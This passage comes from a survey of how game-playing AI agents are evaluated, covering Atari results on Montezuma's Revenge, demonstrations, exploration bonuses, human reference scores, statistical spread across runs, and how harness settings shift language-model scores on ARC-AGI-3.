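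At 387 points the program was returning the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a loop that hit no new bricks. Exact positions from memory could not fix that, and all the later gains came from better tactics. Codex studied a video and a log of the last steps, then added a rule that shifted the paddle's target whenever the program had gone too long without scoring, which raised the score to 507. A better response to fast, low balls raised it to 839, and an adjustment for the last bricks raised it to the maximum of 864.

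Codex then replaced the part of the program that read RAM with one that found the objects by colour. The image-only program scored 310, then 428, then 864, after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng warns against describing this as learning Breakout from images in 14,504 steps, because the program already contained the tactics that Codex had found with RAM.

Codex had already used 43,303 steps by the time the RAM version scored 387. Adding the later 14,504 gives 57,807, which is still too low because it omits the steps that took the RAM version from 387 to 864. Developing the image-only program therefore took at least four times the quoted 14,504 steps. Its score of 864 is still a fair measure of how well it plays from the screen, because the finished program reads only the picture.

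### Programs written over object lists

Other recent work gives the language model an object list from the start. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) had a model write and revise Python programs for three Atari games, with OCAtari supplying each object's position, size and velocity. The Pong program won 21–0 after 43 minutes of training, while DQN scored 20 after ten hours and PPO scored 19 after nearly two and a half. The Breakout program scored 353, compared with 302 for DQN and 443 for PPO. The Space Invaders program scored 1,200, compared with 1,383 for DQN and 939 for PPO.

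The programs also had advantages beyond the object lists. Kuang and colleagues divided each one into functions suited to the game, such as one that predicts the ball's path. For Breakout they added a function for aiming at valuable bricks and digging tunnels through the wall, and the harness served a new ball automatically after each lost life. The programs' advantage in training time also depends on the hardware settings of the learner they are compared with. Kuang and colleagues note that a highly optimised learner running 32 copies of Breakout can reach about 450 points in 33 minutes, a higher score in less time than their program.

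*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) used less game-specific guidance. Its model, Claude Haiku 4.5, received OCAtari's object lists with velocities and wrote one program per episode for up to 20 episodes. The programs beat PPO, which was trained for 20 million steps, on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lost to it on Pong, Breakout and Freeway.

In Pong, one revision raised the score from −8 to +18. The old program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height. The new one aimed for where the ball would be five steps later:

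predicted height = current height + 5 × vertical velocity

It also halved the paddle's error tolerance. The model found this after only seven calls and 25,312 steps of play. But the harness had already located the ball and measured its velocity, and the general instructions had advised the model to act on where objects were going. An agent that starts from pixels has to learn for itself that the small moving square matters and how to follow it from one frame to the next.

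PPO normally learns Atari games from the screen. If it did so here, the gap in steps reflects both a better way of learning and an easier input, and the experiment can't separate the two. The comparison would be fairer with a network trained on the same object lists, or with a program that has to find the objects itself. Codex did the latter in Weng's image mode, where its lead over PPO had disappeared by 10 million steps.

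Two other choices favour the programs. Ahmed and colleagues report the median, over three runs, of each run's best episode, although 72% of all episodes scored below the best program found so far in their run. They also report that a program picks an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 for PPO, but they start timing from a finished observation, which excludes the work of turning the picture into a list of objects.

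The results do support the narrower claim that a language model, given a clean description of the objects on screen, can write a good controller for a fast, reactive game after very little play. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs structured input, and suggest that planning may work better in games that require looking far ahead. Neither team tried Montezuma's Revenge, where an object list would show the key from the first frame but not the route to it.

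## What do human demonstrations and prior knowledge supply?

A demonstration shows an agent how to reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge, whereas an object list shows only where the key is. Random play so rarely earns a reward in this game that most early agents had almost nothing to learn from. A recording of a person playing shows the first key, the doors after it, many later rewards and one working route between them, so an agent that has the recording doesn't need to discover these itself. It still has to learn when to jump and what to do when it ends up slightly away from where the person stood.

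The main experiments date from 2017 and 2018. Their scores are out of date, but the experiments are still good evidence of how much of an agent's result can come from human demonstrations and prior knowledge.

### Five recorded games

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) gave DQfD, a descendant of DQN, a small set of recorded human games to learn from. For Montezuma's Revenge, the set was five games by one person, who scored between 32,300 and 34,900 points in each. These recordings contain 17,949 steps, or about 20 minutes of play at four frames per step.

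DQfD first trains on the recordings alone, for 750,000 updates. Besides DQN's usual learning rule, it applies a penalty unless the network prefers the person's action by a clear margin:

max over a of [q(s, a) + m(a)] − q(s, a\*)

Here a\* is the action the person took in situation s, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. The penalty disappears once the network's value for the person's action is at least 0.8 higher than its value for every alternative. Without the penalty, the network could give a high value to an action the person never tried, since nothing in the recordings would contradict it. After this stage the agent starts to play, and it learns from a mixture of its own games and the recordings, which stay in its memory permanently.

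Hester and colleagues report that their learner, which used recordings of a person playing, scored 4,739.6 in one table and 4,638.4 in another, although they describe both figures as the best stretch of 3 million steps, averaged over four runs. A similar learner without recordings scored 0.1, and a network that only imitated the person scored 576.3. The learner therefore needed the recordings, but also had to do more than copy them. Imitation alone probably fails because one small mistake puts the network in a situation that the 20 minutes of recorded play never covered.

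Even DQfD earned only about a seventh of the points in its worst recording. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) used the same five recorded games and reached 29,384 points with a method called Ape-X DQfD. It played 128 copies of the game at once and gave more weight to distant rewards. DQfD multiplied the value of a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a reward 300 steps away kept 5% of its value. Ape-X DQfD multiplied it by 0.999, so the same reward kept 74%, and rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be several hundred steps apart. The two methods' scores differed sixfold even though they used identical recordings, so knowing that an agent learned from demonstrations tells us little about how good it is.

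Pohlen and colleagues also removed parts of their method, Ape-X DQfD, one at a time. Scores collapsed on games with rare rewards when they removed the recordings, but hardly changed when they removed the imitation penalty. This suggests that the recordings helped mainly by showing the agent where the rewards were. The finding may not hold for other methods, since removing the same penalty hurt DQfD, and Ape-X DQfD had applied it to only one of the five games.

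### Learning from YouTube videos

DQfD needs recordings from the agent's own emulator, with every button press and reward. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) instead used ordinary gameplay videos, which differ in colour, size and picture quality and don't show which buttons the player pressed.

In the first stage of their method, a network trains on three videos of the game to estimate how far apart in time two frames are, and how far apart in time a frame and a sound are. It can do this only by detecting things that change as the game progresses, such as the character's position and the items in the inventory. In the second stage, a program turns a fourth video into a series of checkpoints, about one for every second of play. The agent earns half a point whenever its screen is similar enough to one of the next two checkpoints.

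The agent now gets frequent rewards in a game that offers very few. It averaged 58,175.1 points when it trained on both the checkpoints and the game's score, and 37,232.7 when it trained on the checkpoints alone. The same learner without a video never scored. (A comparison table in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* lists 41,098 for this method, so it is safer to take such figures from the original paper.)

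The agent's network takes as input the screen and two numbers that measure how close the agent is to the next two checkpoints, so the agent presumably needs the trail during the scored game as well. This changes what conclusions the score supports. DQfD's agent needs its recordings only while it learns.

### The backward algorithm

Tim Salimans and Richard Chen wrote *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* at OpenAI. Their agent had one recording, worth 71,500 points and about 15 minutes long. The backward algorithm uses it as follows:

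1. Load a saved position from near the end of the recording. The program picks it at random from a small group of neighbouring positions, so that the agent doesn't always start from exactly the same place.
2. Feed the network the stretch of the recording just before that position, so that its short-term memory holds what a player would have seen.
3. Let the agent play on from there, and compare its points with what the person earned from the same position onwards.
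4. Update the network with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, in this case PPO.
5. When at least 20% of the attempts equal or beat the person, move the starting point a little earlier.
6. Repeat until the agent starts from the beginning of the game.

In the first room, the agent starts right in front of the key and needs a single jump to reach it. Once it can do that, it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. At each stage it has only one new thing to learn, because it already knows how to do the rest.

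Salimans and Chen use a toy problem to show how starting at the end and working backwards reduces the number of steps needed to learn a task. A walker must choose correctly between two actions at each of N steps, and falls off a cliff if it chooses wrongly. If it always starts at the beginning, it needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward by chance. If it starts at the end and works backwards, it must master N positions, each taking roughly N steps, or N² in total. For N = 20, that is about 400 steps instead of about a million.

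The method requires permission to use a recording, which supplies the route, and state resets, which let the agent practise any part of it directly. Without resets, the agent would have to play the first 14 minutes correctly every time to practise the last minute. Resets also helped Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novice players, make the recording. Their tool let them reverse time and correct their mistakes.

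The trained agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the recording. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature Salimans and Chen had not known about. The score is good evidence that a network can learn a very long route and improve on it. Learning from a quarter-hour recording took about 50 billion frames of training, equivalent to 26 years of continuous play. Salimans and Chen had the resources for only one such run, so nobody knows how reliably the method reaches this score. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall.

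| Method | What people supplied | Resets in training | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD | Five games with button presses and rewards | No | 4,739.6 |
| Ape-X DQfD | The same five games | No | 29,384 |
| YouTube method | Four videos | No | 58,175.1 |
| Backward algorithm | One game with its saved positions | Yes | 74,500 |

The last two rows differ in their recordings, networks and amounts of training, so the gap between them can't be attributed to resets. Other evidence on resets is mixed. Aytar and colleagues found little benefit from restarting their agent from positions along its own path, perhaps because the checkpoints already gave it enough guidance. Salimans and Chen found that starting from recorded positions helped very little unless the starting point moved gradually from the end of the recording to the beginning. A clean test would train the same network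 on the same recording with and without resets, but none of these papers includes one.

### When the agent makes its own demonstrations

The backward algorithm needs a series of saved positions and the points earned along the way. It works the same whether a person or a program produced them. Go-Explore and GowU both run it on lines of play that their own searches found, which Mhammedi and Cohan call "self-generated demonstrations". GowU stores only positions, so its network has no moves to copy.

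When the program finds a route itself instead of taking it from a human recording, its score is also evidence of exploration. But the program then depends more on resets, because it uses them to find the route as well as to practise it.

### What a language model may already know

A language model's training text may already contain demonstrations of a game, even if the evaluator supplies none. Players have been writing walkthroughs and drawing maps of popular games for decades. The training text may also include hobbyists' listings of Atari machine code, from which a model could learn which byte of memory holds the room number.

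A harness can stop a model from looking up source code or walkthroughs, but it can't remove what the model has already learned from them. The rules for Codex's Atari runs prohibited reading a game's source code, and reports of GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal say that it had no walkthrough. Both conditions concern only what the model could use during the run. Portal came out in 2007 and has many published guides, so the model may have already known how to solve some rooms. A guide would make those rooms easier, but the model still had to carry out the solutions itself.

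People use what they already know when they play a new game. Aytar and colleagues point out that a person sees at once that a skull means danger and that a key opens a door. An agent that starts from random play has to learn these things by dying and by luck. Such general knowledge is useful in almost any game, and there is no good reason to stop a model from using it in a test of general ability. A memorised route through one particular pyramid is different, because it helps in no other game. If the purpose is to test exploration, the test doesn't work on a model that remembers the route, because the model doesn't need to explore.

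### GPT-4o in the first room

Knowing the goal may not be enough. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games with rare rewards, without training it on them. The harness gave the model four screens, a list of the available actions and a prompt asking which one it would take to beat the game. The prompt did not name the game or explain its aim.

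In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly identified that it needed to get the key, but it scored 0 because it couldn't time the moves it had worked out. Sasso and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". In Freeway, where the player crosses a road and the right move is nearly always up, the model scored 21, compared with a human score of 29.6.

The harness probably contributed to the failure. Jumping over the skull takes several coordinated decisions, but the four screens covered just over a second of play, and the prompt included no record of earlier moves or plans. GPT-4o therefore had to work out at every decision what it had been trying to do.

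The test also used an old model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the score of zero doesn't show what current models can do. Codex's 400-point route is from 2026, but it is a fixed sequence of moves, so it doesn't show whether a current model could play the first room by looking at the screen and choosing each move.

Sasso and colleagues also used the model's knowledge as a kind of demonstration. They let GPT-4o take over from a PPO learner for short periods in Freeway, and over 100,000 steps the learner improved faster than it did alone. They chose Freeway because GPT-4o's advice was known to be good there, and they present the gain as an upper bound.

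### Adding and removing knowledge

One way to measure the effect of prior knowledge is to vary it on purpose. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, turned the memory contents of 23 Atari games into written descriptions and tested three small open models under four conditions:

- the description alone
- the description with telling nouns such as "ghost" replaced by "item"
- the description plus a summary of the game's manual
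- the description plus an extract from a game by a trained PPO agent

Manuals and demonstrations helped most consistently, more than doubling scores on average, but the scores were very low to begin with. In over 90% of cases, the models stayed below a tenth of human performance. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading models at the time.

Replacing the nouns is a clever but incomplete check, because Li and colleagues left the introductory summary of the game unchanged. A model could still work out which game it was playing and use what it already knew about that game.

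### Games with few guides

A stricter check is to use a game the model is unlikely to have read about. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with two Pokémon games, Brown and Prism. Both are ROM hacks, official games whose programs fans altered to create new regions and rules.

The first test was to ask models how to progress through each game. They correctly described almost every step of the official games Red and Crystal, but less than 30% of the steps in the fan-made ones. GPT-5, for example, explained that to enter one city in Red, the player can buy a drink from a vending machine on a department store's roof and give it to thirsty guards. A new player would have to find that out by exploring.

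Ashok and colleagues then had the same agent, running Gemini-3.6-Flash, play both kinds of game. On the first frame of Red, it planned to trigger a meeting with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. It could not have learned from the screen that this would work. Within 100 rounds it had chosen its first Pokémon, beaten its rival, walked to the next city and returned with a parcel. It then got stuck because its memory system failed and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon again. In Brown, it wandered in and out of houses in the starting town. It never went to the professor, who was in the next town to the south, and never got a Pokémon. Ashok and colleagues saw the same contrast between Crystal and Prism.

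This is strong evidence that knowledge of Red inflates scores on Red. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the games also differ in difficulty. In Red, the professor appears as soon as the player tries to leave town, while in Brown the player has to go to another town to find him. Some of the agent's trouble may come from Brown's less helpful opening.

Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree. The GameBoyWorlds project page describes fan-made games only as "considerably less exposed" to models in training. A model that can't answer questions about Brown has still learned how Pokémon battles work and that the player has to collect gym badges. Questions also measure knowledge imperfectly, since a model may recognise a place in play that it couldn't describe when asked. A game that passes this check may not stay unfamiliar, because once a benchmark makes it well known, people write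 about it, and later models may train on what they wrote.

Test designers can avoid some of these problems by keeping their games secret, as VideoGameBench does with three of its ten, or by building new ones. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark, consists of small, purpose-built games, and Ashok and colleagues report that models have already reached 99.9% on it. Current models can therefore work out some unfamiliar games, and the failure in Brown does not show that they are generally unable to learn. Brown is much longer and more complicated than those puzzles, and Gemini-3.6-Flash was not the strongest model available.

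Another part of GameBoyWorlds tests whether a model can write its own guide. A program explored a game with no goal except to reach unfamiliar screens, and the open model Gemma-4-31B turned the most surprising moments into written advice. With this advice, the model's success on short tasks rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket, and from 66% to 72% in Sword of Hope 2, a game the program had not explored. In the detective game Deja Vu, the advice cut the model's success by more than a quarter. The average across all ten games rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Such a guide would count as the system's own discovery, like the routes Go-Explore finds, but so far it is much less dependable than what people have written.

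A further experiment could test whether the agent did worse in Brown because it lacked knowledge of the game or because the game is harder. Researchers could give the agent a short walkthrough of the opening and run it again. If it then got as far as it did in Red, missing knowledge would be the main explanation. If it stayed in the starting town, the game itself or the harness would be the more likely cause.

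## How do the Atari results compare when the protocol is held fixed?

When researchers hold the protocol fixed, much of the apparent progress on Montezuma's Revenge before 2020 disappears. Agents that earn a bonus for exploring still beat agents that explore at random, but the newer bonuses do little better than the oldest, and the bonuses help much less on other games.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) explained that this had been hard to notice because published agents differed in their use of resets, training frames and sticky actions, which made it nearly impossible to judge the field's progress. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) gave a fuller comparison.

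### One learner, six ways to explore

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent trains on the sum

game reward + β × bonus

where β sets the weight of the bonus. The published score counts only the game's own points.

The oldest bonus in the comparison uses pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen a screen like the current one. A model gives the screen a probability ρ, and ρ′ is the probability it would give after seeing that screen once more. Then

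N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), and the bonus is 1/√N

If ρ is 0.25 and would rise to 0.2574, N is about 25 and the bonus is 0.2. If ρ is 0.01 and would rise to 0.0198, N is about 1 and the bonus is 1. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested pseudo-counts with two such models, CTS and PixelCNN. They also tested ICM, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the result of its own actions, and random network distillation (RND), the measure of familiarity that GowU later used.

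Two methods had no bonus. One was ε-greedy exploration, which picks a random action now and then, and the other was NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights. All six used the same version of Rainbow, with sticky actions in training and scoring, and no life signal. The averages over five runs on Montezuma's Revenge were as follows:

| Method | 10 million frames | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
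|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 2 | 2,790 | 5,189 | 5,199 |
| Pseudo-counts, CTS | 232 | 2,550 | 5,119 | 5,028 |
| Pseudo-counts, PixelCNN | 18 | 2,529 | 4,365 | 4,652 |
| ICM | 0 | 1,161 | 2,450 | 2,796 |
| NoisyNets | 13 | 2,493 | 2,486 | 2,435 |
| ε-greedy | 1 | 553 | 780 | 780 |

RND finished only 171 points ahead of the older CTS method. The ranking also depends on the number of frames. CTS was far ahead at 10 million frames. At 50 million, NoisyNets was level with both pseudo-count methods, but it finished with about half their score.

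Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may be due more to better learners than to better exploration. Their data support this for comparisons between exploration bonuses, since each bonus did better with Rainbow than in its original paper. But a bonus can still help on this game. With the learner fixed, adding RND raised the score to almost seven times that of ε-greedy.

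### The advantage on other games

The researchers then ran the same agents on the other hard-exploration games, where the ranking from Montezuma's Revenge did not hold. On Gravitar, ε-greedy exploration scored 1,999 and no other method passed 1,442. On Freeway, all six methods scored between 33.6 and 33.9, and on Pitfall! none scored above zero.

Across 60 games, the exploration bonuses helped on a few and hurt on about as many. CTS raised the Seaquest score from 16,045 to 27,028 but cut the Robotank score from 65 to 34. RND lowered the Chopper Command score from 12,578 to 2,675. Across the whole set, only NoisyNets, one of the weakest methods on Montezuma's Revenge, beat ε-greedy exploration by a significant margin.

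The researchers had followed common practice and tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, which could have caused this result, so they tuned CTS and RND again on five easier games. Both still did much better than ε-greedy exploration on Montezuma's Revenge and still brought little benefit on most other games, so the choice of tuning game explains little of the result. Extending training to a billion frames also didn't help much, and only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

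The comparison is limited because a common learner may suit some bonuses better than others. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* combined its bonus with other changes, including a higher discount factor (0.999 instead of 0.99), which gives more weight to distant rewards and greatly improved its results. Ali Taïga and colleagues kept 0.99 for every method and left out the other changes. Their experiment therefore fairly tests the RND bonus, but not the complete RND agent, which averaged 8,152 points with almost ten times as many frames.

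The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. In the RND paper, PPO scored 2,497 without a bonus, and adding RND roughly tripled its score. The Go-Explore team wrote in the same year that ordinary reinforcement learning usually scores 400 or less. An agent with 5,000 points would score about twice the first baseline and more than 12 times the second.

### When sticky actions decide the ranking

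Fixing a setting at one value makes a comparison fair, but a different value might produce a different winner. The RND paper also tested an agent that differed only in its bonus, which rewarded errors in predicting the next screen. This agent scored 400, and the researchers saw it moving back and forth between two rooms. When the game's character stands near the edge of a room, a randomly repeated ("sticky") action can determine whether he crosses, so the agent can never predict the next screen reliably and the bonus never fades. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that watches static forever because it can't predict it.

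*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested two related bonuses with sticky actions off and on. BYOL-Explore rewards errors in predicting a network's summary of future screens, and BYOL-Hindsight modifies it to cope with randomness. The two explored equally well with sticky actions off. With sticky actions on, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost at once when it trained on the bonus alone, and did only slightly better when it also received the game's rewards. BYOL-Hindsight still found most of the rooms with or without the game's rewards. Each setting had only three runs, but the difference was large. Testing only with sticky actions off would have made the two methods look equally good.

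### World records as the human reference

The usual human reference for Atari comes from DeepMind's 2015 DQN paper. Toromanoff and colleagues call it a beginner's standard and argue that it makes claims of superhuman play misleading. Their benchmark, SABER, fixes the game settings and replaces this reference with the world record, so a score of 100% means matching the record.

Changing the reference score affects the results more than any of the settings. Rainbow's published scores have a median of about 200% on the usual scale, which suggests an agent twice as good as a person, but only 4.20% when measured against world records. Switching to the standard settings then made the smaller difference described earlier, and reduced the number of games on which Rainbow beat the record from two to one.

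A later agent's score needs the same correction. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) presents NGU, which combines a bonus for novelty within the current game with one for novelty over the whole of training. Its median on the usual scale was 1,344%, which falls well short of complete mastery because the median for the human record holders is about 4,400%.

The usual human reference is also easier to exceed by a wide margin in some games than in others. In Video Pinball, random play scores 15,721 and the human reference is 17,668, so an agent needs only 35,000 points for a human-normalized score of about 990%. In Freeway, the human reference is 29.6 and the record is 38, so no agent can get far above 100%. A mean over many games therefore depends heavily on a few titles with weak references. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the median and count how many games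 fall into each of five classes, from "failing" (below 1% of the record) to "superhuman" (above 100%). Rainbow fell into the two lowest classes on most games.

World records have drawbacks too. A record is one person's best game, while an agent's score is usually an average. For a few games, the researchers also had to estimate the record from other figures, such as distance travelled. Although world records are a better standard for claims that an agent has surpassed all people, they are a poor one for claims that it plays as well as an ordinary person.

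### The Montezuma's Revenge results side by side

The table below lists the main results on Montezuma's Revenge. The CoEX result uses the bonus from *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The scores for MEME, BYOL-Hindsight and Go-Explore without domain knowledge come from Mhammedi and Cohan, who list them for comparison with GowU. MEME is the successor to Agent57, a DeepMind agent that built on NGU. A dash means that the detail is not given with the score.

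| Agent | Sticky actions | Resets in learning | Demonstrations | Domain knowledge | Frames | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts, original | – | No | No | No | 100 million | – | 3,700 |
| Pseudo-counts (CTS) with Rainbow | Yes | No | No | No | 200 million | 5 | 5,028 |
| RND with Rainbow | Yes | No | No | No | 200 million | 5 | 5,199 |
| RND, original | Yes | No | No | No | 1.97 billion | – | 8,152 |
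| MEME | Yes | No | No | No | – | – | 9,429 |
| PPO with CoEX | Yes | No | No | – | 2 billion | 3 | 11,618 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | Yes | No | No | No | – | 3 | about 14,517 |
| Go-Explore | Not in the search | Yes | No | No | – | 5 | 43,791 |
| Single-demonstration agent | No | Yes | One game | – | 50 billion | 1 | 74,500 |
| GowU | Yes | Yes | No | A rule against one bug | 19 to 24 billion | 10 | 196,312 |
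| Go-Explore | Not in the search | Yes | No | Yes | – | – | 1,731,645 |

GowU's total includes ten searches of 400 million frames for each training run, plus the 15 to 20 billion frames of training. The BYOL-Hindsight score is approximate because Mhammedi and Cohan read it off a graph.

The scores in the last column come from different protocols, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show progress. The two Rainbow rows with bonuses can be compared directly, and their scores are nearly equal. CoEX and the original RND agent are almost directly comparable, because the CoEX experiments copied RND's setup. But the CoEX table gives the highest average that each run reached during training, while the RND figure is the average at the end, so part of CoEX's lead of about 3,500 points may come from this difference in reporting.

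BYOL-Hindsight is harder to compare because its paper gives the length of training as 3 million learner steps, or updates to the network. An agent can see very different amounts of play in the same number of updates. Toromanoff and colleagues showed this with Rainbow-IQN, their improved version of Rainbow. Collecting experience from ten copies of the game instead of one increased the number of frames the agent saw from 200 million to about 1.2 billion. With the same number of updates, its score on Asterix rose from 28,015 to 274,491.

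The four scores above 40,000 points all came from agents that used resets in learning, and none of the lower scores did. This fits the evidence that resets help a great deal, but the agents also differ in their learners and budgets, so the table alone can't show how much resets contributed. Better evidence comes from comparing Go-Explore's two versions with domain knowledge, one that used resets and one that had to return to earlier states by itself.

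GowU and Go-Explore without domain knowledge used similar methods. GowU's lead of about 150,000 points is too large to dismiss, but its network also received the screen from the moment it last earned a reward. This extra image helps it tell apart visits to the same room at different stages of the game.

SABER would exclude all four of these agents because it requires every game to begin from the same starting state in both training and scoring. It also prohibits using information about lives, which GowU used to decide which copies of the game to discard. The four agents should therefore be ranked separately from agents that learn by playing from the start of the game.

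### Is 196,312 a superhuman score?

The answer depends on the person chosen for comparison. GowU's average compares with three human scores as follows:

| Human reference | Score | GowU's average relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reference player | 4,753 | 41 times |
| Expert score cited by the Go-Explore team | 34,900 | 5.6 times |
| World record | 1,219,200 | 16% |

Toromanoff and colleagues got the human record from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video game records, on July 25, 2019. The 16% figure uses SABER's scale but is not a SABER result, and it favours the person because it compares GowU's average with a person's best game. GowU's best run averaged 263,111, or about 22% of the record.

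Only Go-Explore with domain knowledge beat the record, averaging about 42% higher. We can reasonably say that GowU plays the game far better than an ordinary person. Calling it "superhuman" without naming a reference would suggest more than that, since at least one person had scored about six times as much.

Points are also an imperfect measure of how well an agent explores. Mhammedi and Cohan report that some of their highest-scoring networks go back and forth between the first room and the next, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. The reappearing key is a legitimate feature of the game, and agents that use it can finish levels faster, so a higher score may come from visiting less of the pyramid.

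Players can also collect 1,000-point rewards indefinitely in a treasure room by repeating a certain sequence of moves. GowU's scoring program discards any game with 30 or more such rewards in a row. A group without this rule could publish a much higher score for an agent that had only found the trick.

### Best runs, averages and small numbers of runs

An agent's score can depend on whether researchers report its average or its best game. The original pseudo-count agent averaged 3,700 points, below the 5,199-point average of RND with Rainbow, but it reached 6,600 in its best game. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the same peak of 6,600 for another agent, which visited 14 rooms, one fewer than the pseudo-count agent.

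RND shows an even wider spread. A version trained on 32 copies of the game averaged 7,570 points, and one run scored 17,500 in its best game. With 1,024 copies, the average was 10,070 and the best run averaged 14,415. Reporting the best run also favours groups that can do more runs, since they are more likely to get a lucky one.

Averages are steadier, but an average of only a few runs can still mislead. The RND researchers found a large discrepancy when they repeated a five-run experiment with ten new runs. They think that a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, lead to very different scores, though changes in their code may also have contributed. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a much better route, all five runs in a set will miss it 33% of the time, and the method will then look much weaker than it is.

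An interval shows how much an average might change if the researchers repeated the experiment. GowU's ten runs had a mean of 196,312 and a standard deviation of 49,670. A 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± t × (standard deviation / √number of runs)

where t is a multiplier that grows as the number of runs shrinks. For ten runs t is 2.26, so the margin is 2.26 × 49,670 / √10, or about 35,500 points. With the same mean and spread but fewer runs, the interval would be much wider:

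| Runs | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 160,800 to 231,800 |
| 5 | 134,600 to 258,000 |
| 3 | 72,900 to 319,700 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The shape of the distribution would be hard to check with only three runs. GowU's median of 189,151 is close to its mean, so the result doesn't come from a few extreme runs. Each of the ten scores is an average over five random seeds, so scores from single training attempts would probably vary more.

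Even the three-run interval lies entirely above Go-Explore's 43,791, so chance is unlikely to explain GowU's lead. But the interval covers only variation between runs, so it doesn't account for any differences in the rules the two teams used.

Chance matters much more when the gap is small. If one of the five RND runs with Rainbow had scored 1,000 points less, the average would have fallen by 200 and CTS would have come first. SABER's comparison of Rainbow with Rainbow-IQN has a similar weakness. Rainbow-IQN's median was 3.13% of the world record and Rainbow's was 2.83%, with only one run for most games. On the 14 games with five runs each, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 points for each agent, which makes it about 0.28 for the difference between them. The 0.3-point lead is therefore weak evidence that Rainbow-IQN is better overall. The evidence from Asteroids is stronger,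 because in all five runs Rainbow-IQN learned to play without ever losing, and Rainbow never did.

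## How far does the harness move the scores of language-model agents?

Changing the harness can affect a language model's score more than changing the model does. In a September 2026 test, one model scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in another, with the same reasoning setting and the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games. Most of the recent evidence on this question comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, purpose-built games.

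### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, describes the games and the scoring. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and a click, but gets no explanation of what they do or how to win. A game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly.

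The score measures how few actions the agent needs compared with people who saw the game for the first time. For each completed level it is

min((h / a)², 1.15)

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, so finishing only the first of six levels earns less than 5% of the game. Thinking and running code cost nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions.

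The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. When it came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5% on the semi-private set.

At that time ARC Prize intended its official leaderboard to use "no harness", meaning a short prompt and no tools. It had two reasons. First, a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games, as the Brute might have done on Atari. Second, a harness designed around a few public games may help only on games like them. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Even a short prompt with no tools is a harness, because the setup determines how much of its own history the model can see.

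### Two settings in July 2026

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tells how the company investigated a low score. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In the recorded attempts, the model thought for a long time about each action and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of this to two features of the official harness:

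- After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans and conclusions that had led to them.
- When the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, so the model gradually lost its record of moves as well.

OpenAI then connected the model to the games through a newer programming interface and turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns. Compaction summarises a long history instead of deleting its oldest part. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure and charge for text). GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading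 model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The model could write less and still play better because it no longer had to work out the game afresh before every move. Since the model and the games stayed the same, the improvement is good evidence that the harness had lowered its scores. The 25-point gain came from changing both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, but says this made little difference because most of the text is grids, in which one character is about one token.

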